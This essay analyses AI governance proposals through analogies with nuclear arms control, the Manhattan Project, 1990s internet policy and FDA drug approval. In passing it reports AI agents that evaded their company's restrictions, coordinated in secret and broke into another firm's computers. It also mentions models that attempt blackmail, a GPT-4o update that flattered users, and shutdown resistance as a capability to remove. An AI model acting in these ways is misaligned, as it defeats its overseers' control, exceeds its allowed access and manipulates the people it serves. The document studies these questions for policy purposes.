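Two years later, Guterres told the Council that the world had "risen to the challenge" of dangerous technologies before, "from nuclear arms control to aviation safety" (UN News, 2025). At the same meeting, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, recalled that nuclear weapons had been the UN's central concern at its founding, according to the Stimson Center. That week, more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must not cross, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as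 leaders gather at UN* (2025). The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for such lines in September 2026, The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reported.

Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, had made a similar comparison before a UK House of Commons committee in January 2023. He suggested that governments might control AI as they do nuclear weapons if they came to see it as comparably dangerous. In Canada, Bengio urged a parliamentary committee in early 2024 to pass a national AI law quickly. The bill, which lapsed in January 2025, covered AI systems used in trade and commerce and did not propose an international inspectorate.

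### A ban, an appeal and an accord

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went beyond inspection and proposed a ban. Sanders had earlier cited the disarmament talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev as instructive for AI. When they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, its full text was not public and its support was unclear, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

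*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, gives two definitions of the systems that nobody could develop or deploy. One covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Work on less advanced but still powerful systems would pause until the new department had set rules and a process for reviewing models. The department would monitor frontier systems, oversee the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

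Under the "match or exceed" definition, a prosecutor could argue soon after enactment that some models were already illegal, because by late 2026 the best models matched skilled people at many kinds of office work. Companies would reply that the models still fail at things most adults find easy. The bill would need a much more precise test to settle the dispute.

Its nuclear comparison is in the penalties. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning the government would dissolve it, and a person could spend up to 20 years in prison. The summary likens these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But federal law punishes building a nuclear weapon more harshly, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The 20-year maximum matches the one for helping a foreign terrorist power with a weapons programme.

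The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere. It isn't a treaty, so other countries would have no new obligations until a president negotiated some. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* bases the case for the bill mostly on recent events, especially the July incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got around the company's restrictions and coordinated in secret. It also quotes AI companies' promises to halt development if they could not make it safe.

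On the day the sponsors unveiled the bill, Altman and Amodei appealed to the UN Security Council for safeguards. Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to adopt common testing standards. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said the international community "must now regulate AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any new global governance structure. Britain's foreign secretary promised to pursue a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

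Six days later, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The accord is about today's frontier models. Trump ordered federal agencies that same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the phrase means something quite different in the accord than in the Sanders bill.

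*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems. This is close to how listed American companies oversee their accounts, and has little to do with arms control. But the accord has no equivalent of the prison sentences that executives can face for knowingly certifying false accounts, or of the federally supervised board that inspects the auditors.

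Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duties, although it allows that governments may eventually turn its measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, then advising Trump on AI, presented it as companies accepting responsibility. *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* (Steinbock, 2026) asks who could make a company stop if an auditor found a dangerous capability. Under the accord, only the company's own managers and directors could.

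The table compares these proposals with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

| Proposal | Limits | Inspection | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No nuclear weapons for most members | IAEA safeguards | Possible Security Council sanctions |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Restrictions on deployment | International inspections, audits and tests | None stated |
| Bengio, 2023 | Restrictions on systems with unacceptable risk | International monitoring | None stated for countries |
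| Altman, 2026 | Safety standards | Certification of countries and companies | Loss of access to models and markets |
| Sanders-Casar bill | A ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | A federal department, within the US | Prison, or dissolution of the company |
| Amodei at the UN, 2026 | No use of AI to build biological weapons | Verification methods, still to be developed | None stated |
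| White House accord | None on capability, but models should not hack | Auditors inside and outside each company | None |

### What an inspector could count

Nuclear accounting works because material can't be in two places at once. If a thief takes 10 kg of plutonium, the plant has 10 kg less. If a thief copies an AI model, the original stays on the developer's computers, so an inspector who checked them would find nothing missing.

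Supporters of verification reply that inspectors could count chips and data centres instead, and OpenAI's post suggests tracking energy use as well. That would work for the largest training runs. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations on H100s would draw about 60 megawatts, including servers and cooling, enough to power about 50,000 American homes. A government would struggle to hide that from satellites and electricity records.

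If training methods keep improving sixfold a year, a run three years later would need only about 0.3 megawatts to produce the same capability, roughly as much power as a large supermarket uses. Nuclear inspectors have had a similar problem as enrichment plants became easier to hide. The first American plants were among the largest buildings in the world, but Iran later built a centrifuge plant inside a mountain, and Western governments revealed it in 2009.

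Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing, because the same chips can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. The tools for checking this are immature. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary.

Private ownership is a smaller obstacle than Guterres's remarks might suggest. The IAEA already inspects privately owned reactors in Japan, because the Japanese government accepted safeguards and its laws bind the owners. An AI treaty could work the same way.

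Deciding which governments must accept inspection is harder. The IAEA does most of its inspecting in countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agreement would have to cover the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. The treaty Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 is a closer precedent. Under it, the two countries eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. But inspectors could watch a missile being destroyed without learning how to build one, while someone who examines a frontier model closely enough to judge its dangers might learn how to reproduce it. Hatz describes a similar difficulty in nuclear safety cooperation, where research found that the more complex the technology was, the more the two sides had to trust each other before they could share anything useful.

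### Danger and delay

AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents alarmed many people by breaking into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the US government still told the Security Council that such worries didn't justify new global rules. Supporters of a treaty sometimes suggest that a worse accident would change this. Hiroshima is weak evidence for that view, since the Baruch Plan failed even though every government in 1946 knew what the atomic bomb had done.

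The nuclear system was also slow to take shape. The IAEA opened 12 years after the bombing of Hiroshima, and the treaty took effect almost 25 years after it. If AI followed the same schedule from the release of ChatGPT, it would have an agency in 2034 and a treaty in 2047. OpenAI wrote in its post that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields by 2033.

Smaller agreements can take effect much faster. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments negotiated a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours, and it was in force by the end of October. This may be the most useful nuclear precedent for AI now. Before Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington and Beijing had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according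 to Borenstein and Peltz. A notification agreement does not require counting chips or defining superintelligence, but it depends on the developer noticing the incident. According to the Sanders announcement, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done.

Hatz also defends the nuclear comparison by arguing that it widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss. For a few years after 1944, serious officials considered handing the most powerful technology in the world to an international body, which would have seemed absurd shortly before. One group has revived that idea for AI, while admitting that it has no modern precedent. This is a reasonable argument for studying the Baruch Plan, since a crisis could again make governments consider ideas they would normally dismiss, but a weaker one for calling such a plan an IAEA for AI, because the name suggests that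 the institution has already been tried.

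## The arms race, the early internet and the case against new rules

Some people cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that produced the first atomic bombs in 1945, to argue that the United States must build the most powerful AI before China does. In their view, any rule that slows American developers weakens national security. Many of them also cite the internet of the 1990s, because the federal government mostly didn't regulate it and American companies came to dominate it.

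### A bomb project without a bomb

The first of 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress on trade and security, approved the report. They wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to give AI equipment the Pentagon's highest priority rating, which makes suppliers fill those orders first.

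The recommendation was a request for money and priority and did not include repealing any rules. The link to lighter regulation came mostly from the political mood. Axios (2025) reported in February that both parties were keen to outcompete China, while Congress and the new Trump administration had little intention of regulating AI companies.

The comparison is flawed because the commission's goal is less clearly defined than the Manhattan Project's. The project's scientists knew they had succeeded on 16 July 1945, when their test device exploded in the New Mexico desert. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, then added that these systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could meet the first description years before the second, so Congress might not know when the programme had finished or which country had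 won.

The bomb project was also a state monopoly under army control. Contractors such as DuPont built and ran much of it, but the government owned the plants, the uranium and the bombs. The commission would instead pay companies that own their models and sell them to the public. In 1946 Congress made the government the sole owner of fissile material and restricted what scientists could publish about it. The Manhattan Project thus led to some of the strictest rules Congress has placed on any technology, which makes it an odd precedent for light regulation.

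### Two lessons from one hearing

On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party questioned three witnesses: Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist; Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network; and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The chairman, John Moolenaar of Michigan, called AI "the space race of the 21st century" and declared a new Cold War in the next sentence, according to the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

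Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the country to pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project". He cited the race with Nazi Germany for the atomic bomb and asked Clark whether the analogy was false. Clark said it was partly "a dis-analogy", because private companies had created the frontier of AI and were still building it. He thought the comparison did hold for the decision to concentrate the main resources, which for AI are energy and computing power, in the United States.

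Torres then used the race to defend tax credits for clean energy. He said China had built more than 400 gigawatts of new generating capacity in 2024 and the United States a little over 50. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation" and praised Stargate, a $500 billion data centre plan. Private investors were to fund Stargate, whereas the government paid for the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money.

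The wartime race also shows that a country can misjudge a rival's progress for years. Germany scaled back its bomb effort in 1942, but the Allies found good evidence of this only in late 1944, and the Americans carried on with theirs. The parallel is limited because China is plainly building advanced AI, but estimates of its speed could still be badly wrong.

Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, connected the race to domestic rules. Congress was then considering a moratorium on state AI laws, and he asked whether going without one would hold the country back. None of the witnesses simply said yes. Mahnken wanted to know the details but said the country had to move forward responsibly, as it had with nuclear technology. Beall said that thousands of state laws would certainly slow companies down, but that the public wanted federal guardrails, and that ideally he would have both guardrails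 and preemption. Clark also wanted a federal framework, and later told Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, that without one, "we should retain optionality to do something at the State level."

Beall used a different piece of nuclear history to argue for early federal rules. He suggested that a laissez-faire approach to nuclear energy had led to an accident, which then led to so much regulation that the country lost access to nuclear power. This history is doubtful, though his advice may be sound. The government had licensed reactors since the 1950s, and utilities were already cancelling orders before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, largely because of rising costs and weak demand for electricity.

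Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, made the case for speed most directly when he said that safety and speed seemed to be "conflicting values". Clark replied that people buy cars because they have airbags and seat belts, and that safety would help American AI companies sell more. Clark's example supports regulation better than it supports relying on the market, since federal rules made both features standard and carmakers fought the airbag rule for years. Mahnken agreed with Johnson, worried that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over possible harms, and suspected that China was having no such conversation.

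Beall made the more useful point that, when it comes to speed, only the gap between the two countries matters. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. A safety review that delays them by one month cuts the lead to five months, but a chip control that delays Chinese developers by two months brings it back to seven. On this view, a race doesn't rule out domestic regulation, but Congress should count the delay a rule causes and make sure the rule is worth it.

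Members also raised the danger at the hearing that people might lose control of AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released "until we know it is safe". Beall described two races, the familiar contest with China and a race towards artificial superintelligence that he called "humanity against time". He asked Congress for a classified programme to test for loss of control, and for a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed close. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of its own system.

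Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said the government should get out of innovators' way, then within five minutes asked about AI that could do its own research in ways people can't control. Clark told him that if a system occasionally tries to blackmail people, nobody would want it to design its own successor. Moran asked where the red line was, and Beall said it was a system that could build its successors. A year later Moran co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

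Lawmakers can use the nuclear arms race to argue for either speed or restraint, because the superpowers feared falling behind and also feared an accident or a war that neither wanted. A lawmaker who cites only the first fear has a case for speed, but nothing in the history of the arms race explains why the second fear should count for less.

### Rules for chips

Moolenaar asked what the country could learn from its control of nuclear technology during the Cold War. Mahnken answered that export controls had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons fairly well because there was "a very well-defined set of technologies" and few people had the knowledge. He added that controls on AI alone would not be enough, since China would improve over time.

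His two conditions are a good test of the analogy. Officials can define an advanced chip, although not always well. Torres had heard that some chips China could still buy after the 2022 controls had less processing power but more memory bandwidth than the best ones. Clark did not say whether this was a fatal flaw, but he wanted the Commerce Department to hire more technical staff to design and enforce the controls. AI fails the second condition because thousands of researchers know how to train a model, and many publish their methods.

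Beall told the committee that smugglers had taken an estimated 100,000 advanced chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in 2024. He added that open release and chip controls are "working at cross purposes", because Chinese developers can run a published model on the chips they already have.

Members and witnesses supported new legal duties as remedies. The Chip Security Act, which Moolenaar had introduced, would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location and require companies to report any diversion they detected to the government. Beall also wanted the Remote Access Security Act, to stop Chinese customers from renting restricted chips through cloud services. Members who thought of AI as an arms race could therefore favour fewer rules on models and more on hardware.

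Others think selling chips is the way to win. At the hearing, Moolenaar raised their argument that strict controls might stop American technology from becoming the world's standard. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a share of the revenue. The two sides agree that there is a race but disagree about what helps China, and the comparison with nuclear weapons can't settle that disagreement.

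### The Genesis Mission

Trump made the Manhattan Project comparison official on 24 November 2025. His executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Officials also compared the effort to the Apollo programme, according to McKenzie's *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (2025).

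The programme is a platform for scientific research. The Energy Department is to combine its supercomputers, federal datasets and AI models so that researchers can work on problems such as fusion energy and new materials. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 such problems and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. It provided no new money and did not set AGI as a goal. Universities and companies can take part, under rules on security and intellectual property.

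The historical link is real, since the department's national laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project. But the order does not create a state monopoly or remove any rule on AI developers. Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* noted that the technology industry had been preparing for a different order, one against state AI laws, which Trump signed 17 days after the Genesis Mission order.

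### The internet as a model

The other historical argument for restraint starts with the Clinton administration. In July 1997 it published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, whose first principle was that the private sector should lead. Governments were to avoid undue restrictions and, where they had to act, keep their rules simple and predictable. In October 1998 Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred states and cities for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access or taxes that discriminated against online commerce. A commission was to study the question in the meantime.

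Supporters of a pause on state AI laws see the same pattern of a young technology, a national market, and a period in which states hold off while Congress learns. At a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race" on 8 May 2025, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, praised Congress and President Clinton for regulating the early internet lightly and contrasted their approach with European regulation.

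Altman testified again. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) compares his two appearances. In 2023 he asked senators for a licensing agency, but this time he said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He also said that different rules in every state would be "quite bad", and that he found it hard to imagine how OpenAI would comply with "50 different sets of regulation".

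The institute, a free-market think tank, plausibly attributes the change partly to politics, since the Trump administration had revoked Biden's AI order and was promoting growth. By 2025 he was also much more concerned about losing ground to China, a risk he had already raised in 2023. DeepSeek's release of a low-cost model that January had made Chinese competition look more serious, and Beall was one of several people who called it a "Sputnik moment".

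Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, gave the proposal its most appealing name. According to his summary for the institute of his 21 May testimony to a House subcommittee, he asked for a "learning period moratorium" on excessive AI regulation and warned that American developers could be squeezed between European rules and what he called the "Sacramento Effect", in which California effectively regulates the whole country.

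### What the 1990s can support

The tax act is a narrow precedent because it limited taxes and left states free to regulate the internet in other ways. In 2002, while the tax moratorium was in force, California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches. Every other state eventually passed one, but Congress still has not passed a general federal version. Moulton made a similar argument at the June hearing, saying that if states could not regulate AI, Congress would lose the chance to learn from them.

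Congress also added rules for the internet in 1998. The same spending law that contained the tax moratorium included the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which restricts the collection of data from children under 13. The closest equivalent for AI would be a pause on some state laws together with a federal rule on the most pressing harm. This history gives less support to a pause without a federal rule.

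Congress also renewed the pause several times and made it permanent in 2016. This may have been good tax policy, but it suggests that a moratorium can't be relied on to end by its deadline.

If the measure is growth, supporters of light rules can point to Google, Amazon and the many other American companies that did well under them. The rules probably helped, but the United States also had abundant venture capital, a huge domestic market and a network that began as a government research project. The European Union also gave some legal protection to companies that host other people's content in 2000, but no equivalent of Google emerged there.

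People who emphasize harms start from social media, as Durbin and Blumenthal did in 2023. Moulton observed that Congress was only now recognizing its dangers, about 20 years after its invention. The same companies produced the growth and the harms, so a fair account has to include both.

A learning period is hard to time. Ten years after the 1997 framework, Facebook had been open to the general public for less than a year and the iPhone had just gone on sale. A commission reporting then would probably have called the light-touch approach a success. People are adopting AI much faster, so its harms may appear sooner, but then ten years would be a very long time to wait.

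### The moratorium fails

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, objected. In the Senate, Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money and negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had asked Altman about Napster two years earlier. Her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. She withdrew her support and offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, which the Senate approved on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

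The vote exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because some senators who supported it joined the majority once the measure was clearly going to lose. Alvarez (2025) reports in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that by November House Republican leaders were considering another attempt through the annual defence act. Trump supported them, saying the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", but Congress left preemption out of that act as well.

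### The case for one rulebook

The defenders' best argument is that the strictest large state may set the rules for everyone, including people who can't vote there, because a developer trains one model, offers it in every state and can't easily build a separate version for each. This argument doesn't depend on a comparison with the 1990s. In the framework it published in March 2026, the White House called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update, and argued that it also affects foreign policy and national security. The argument applies more strongly to training a frontier model than to, say, a landlord in Denver using AI to screen tenants.

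Delay also harms people. Krishnamoorthi began his opening statement at the June hearing with the story of Ann Johnson, who lost her speech after a stroke and can talk again through AI and a brain implant. If conflicting rules delay the next such device, patients will wait longer for help, probably without knowing it. Having to follow many laws also hurts small companies more than large ones, because small companies have fewer customers over whom to spread the legal fees.

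The industry's estimate of the cost is less convincing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). About $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the group's assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

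Counts of state bills can mislead too. The same analysis found 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 but only 131 enacted, or about one in nine. Laws that differ also don't always conflict. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and New York gives them 72 hours. A company can meet both deadlines by reporting to both states within 72 hours, although it has to file twice. Supporters of preemption have a better case when states define the same duty in different ways, or when one state's rule would change a product for everyone.

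### Where preemption stands

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" laws from some of the money in a federal broadband programme. An executive order can direct federal officials and set conditions on some grants, but it can't cancel a state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this objection within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

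Pressure may have influenced Colorado's AI policy despite a lack of legal authority. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law based mostly on notices to consumers. But legislators had already postponed the original act before Trump's order, so the lawsuits were not the only cause. Connecticut, by contrast, enacted a broad AI law despite CCIA's request for a veto.

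| Date | Attempt to displace state AI laws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in the budget bill | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Late 2025 | A provision in the defence act | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits and funding conditions, but no power to cancel laws |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Recommendations to Congress |
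| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission policy statement | Still a proposal in late November |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act in the House | Its sponsor is rewriting the preemption clause |

In its framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework would have stopped states from penalising developers when other people used their models unlawfully, but it exempted general child-protection laws. That exemption brings it a little closer to the 1998 bargain.

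Representatives Obernolte and Trahan went further towards a compromise in the draft they released in June 2026. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and Trahan joined after the announcement of Mythos, a model with striking hacking abilities. Their draft would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. It would also impose federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and outside verification.

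An explanatory note from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) cites the children's privacy law of 1998, passed on the same day as the tax moratorium, as a precedent because state attorneys general help to enforce it. The early internet era therefore also provided a model for federal rules. But Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would be a "generational mistake" because it turned a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

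In July the two sponsors introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, drawn from the draft. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that changes this clause to "floor preemption", under which state laws stronger than the federal one would remain in force.

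Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), so a floor has better prospects than a moratorium. President Trump could still veto such a bill, and the FRONTIER Act itself has only until early January to pass. A floor would also give the industry much less than it wants, because companies would have a national minimum but could still face stricter rules in California or New York. Courts might have to decide which state laws count as stronger. For example, a state law that requires a fuller report within 15 days could be stronger or weaker than a federal law that requires a short one within three.

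## Medicines and approval before release

American drug companies already work under the kind of rule that Altman said in 2025 would be disastrous for AI. Since 1938 they have had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe before selling it, and since 1962 they have also had to show that it works. People who want an "FDA for AI" would put the same burden of proof on AI developers. Their opponents cite the FDA as an example of how caution can lead to deaths.

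### How a drug reaches patients

A company starts by testing a compound on cells and animals, partly to find out what dose is poisonous. It then sends the FDA its results and a plan for testing the drug in people, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. An ethics board also has to approve each trial.

Testing in people usually has three phases, followed by the FDA's review. The trial sizes and lengths in the table come from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. The success rates come from a trade group's analysis of drugs in development between 2011 and 2020.

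| Stage | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share that advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Under 100 | Several months | Safety and dosage | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Up to two years | Efficacy and side effects | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Up to 3,000 | One to four years | Efficacy and adverse reactions | 58% |
| FDA review | None | About 8 to 12 months | Weighing benefits against risks | 91% |

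Multiplying the rates gives a drug's chance of getting from its first human trial to the market:

0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 0.08

Of 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about eight reach patients. Companies abandon most of the others during the trials, so the FDA turns down only about one of the 100. The process takes about ten years.

Before a major trial, the company and the agency agree on an endpoint, the result the trial will measure, such as a fall in blood pressure. If the real goal takes years to observe, they may choose a surrogate endpoint that appears sooner, such as a shrinking tumour. Approval covers a stated use, which the label gives along with the dose and the known risks. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company generally can't promote it for those uses.

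Once the drug is on sale, the manufacturer must report adverse events, and doctors and patients can report them too. The FDA also searches health records for patterns. It can require new warnings or further trials, and it can withdraw its approval.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, reduce this system to two linked powers. The regulator can require a company to run tests, and it can use the results to block the company's next step. Because the company needs permission, it will test more than it otherwise would, and in the way the regulator wants. Most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision.

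The bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 meets only half of this definition, since it requires tests but includes no power to block a release. The Sanders-Casar bill of 2026 comes closer, since it would pause work on powerful systems until a new department had a process for reviewing them. Marcus outlined a fuller version of the FDA model in his written answers to senators in June 2023.

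The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed the most detailed scheme, based on the FDA's oversight of high-risk medical software. This is a better starting point than pills because the FDA has already had to adapt its methods to code. Developers would notify a regulator of large training runs and need approval before releasing a foundation model, a general-purpose model that other companies build on. Existing agencies would separately approve high-risk uses, such as a medical product based on the model. Outside auditors would take part in the review, and regulators could have a harmful model restricted or retired.

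The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls the comparison a "blunt metaphor". The institute, an American research group often critical of the technology industry, convened experts on medicine and AI to discuss it. The resulting study finds that FDA methods suit finished applications, where reviewers can check whether a product does its job. Nobody can list all the possible harms of a foundation model in advance, so the study suggests that the methods financial regulators use to handle risks to the whole banking system may be more useful.

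The two institutes therefore disagree about the stage at which to require approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants it required before a foundation model is released, because a flaw in the model can spread to thousands of products. That is a good reason to control the release, but reviewers would have the most power when they had the least evidence about how people would use the model.

AI Now's more encouraging lesson is that regulation can create knowledge. The law professor Amy Kapczynski has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency made companies find out. If so, the lack of good tests for AI may be a reason to demand them. But good drug tests required more than a legal demand. The FDA's standards took most of a century to develop, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that they developed alongside pharmacology and statistics, with cancer researchers doing much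 to shape the phased trials.

### A trial for a chatbot

The difficulty is easiest to see in a trial protocol. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes an imaginary tool that finds a vein in a patient's arm and guides a robot to take blood. The table compares this tool with a general chatbot.

| | Vein-finding tool | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Taking blood | Almost anything a person can type |
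| Population | Patients who need a blood test | Anyone online, and anyone their actions affect |
| Endpoint | Share of attempts that find the vein | No single measure |
| Dose | One attempt | Varies with time, tools and computing power |

The tool's developers test it on 750 patients, 50 at each of 15 sites, and aim for 98% accuracy. If it succeeds with 735 of them, it meets the target, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. They also check whether it shortens waiting times. A reviewer could compare these results with a nurse's and make a sensible decision.

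The company could describe the chatbot's use as "answering questions". Reviewers would then have to treat good advice about recipes as evidence of good advice about medicines. The company could instead list particular uses, which is how the FDA handles gene editing, which also has many possible applications. But a clinic decides who receives a gene therapy, while a chatbot's user can go from recipes to medicines in the next message.

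A trial of an AI system could easily recruit volunteers, but they would be unlikely to include anyone planning a biological attack. Testers would have to imitate such people and might not be as inventive. Clinical trials also mainly follow the people who take the product, but AI Now observes that AI often affects people who never chose to use it, such as job applicants whom an employer screens with it.

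Choosing the endpoint is harder still. A user may enjoy a conversation that leaves them lonelier a year later, so a model could pass a trial that measured satisfaction but fail one that measured loneliness. Developers already report scores on standard tests, and these could serve as surrogate endpoints if they predict the outcome people care about. But a high score on a chemistry exam doesn't show whether a model's advice will keep a person safe at home.

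The idea of a dose makes some sense for a child's use of AI, since a company could limit daily use. It makes less sense for the model itself, because a developer can let the same model work on an answer for longer, or connect it to a web browser and a bank account. Carpenter and Ezell note that the software around a model can change its risks even if the model stays the same.

A trial becomes possible again if the company narrows its claim. It could test the chatbot as a mathematics tutor for 12-year-olds, used for 30 minutes a day, and compare their exam scores with those of a control group that gets ordinary lessons. The trial would be useful, but success would justify approving the chatbot only for that use.

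### Updates and rare harms

A drug's active ingredient is the same molecule every year, but developers often change AI models. For medical software, the FDA partly addresses this by letting a company submit a change control plan that describes future updates. Changes that stay within the plan do not need a new approval. The vein-finding tool's plan might allow retraining on new images as long as accuracy stays above 98% on a fixed set of tests, but a new use would still need approval.

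A general chatbot has no such simple measure to hold constant. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users complained that it flattered them and praised bad decisions. The company reversed the update within days. It said its standard tests had looked good and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. It had released the update even though some of its testers felt that something was slightly off. A regulator who relied on the same measurements would probably have approved the update too.

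Other companies can also modify a model after its release. Carpenter and Ezell ask when a modified model becomes a new product that needs its own approval, and how far a problem reported in one version applies to the others. Drug regulators can combine thousands of patients' experiences because all the patients took the same substance.

Even a perfect trial would probably miss rare harms. Suppose a chatbot contributes to a serious mental health crisis in one user in 100,000. A trial with 3,000 people would have only about a 3% chance of including even one case. If 500 million people then used the chatbot, about 5,000 would be harmed. Marcus's proposal to release systems in stages would help, because a release to a million people should produce about ten cases, which might be enough for the company to notice a problem if it was looking for one.

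Drug regulators have the same trouble when a side effect resembles a common illness. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, after a trial showed that long-term use raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Individual doctors could easily miss the connection because heart attacks are already common. A chatbot that made loneliness or poor judgement slightly more common would be at least as hard to catch.

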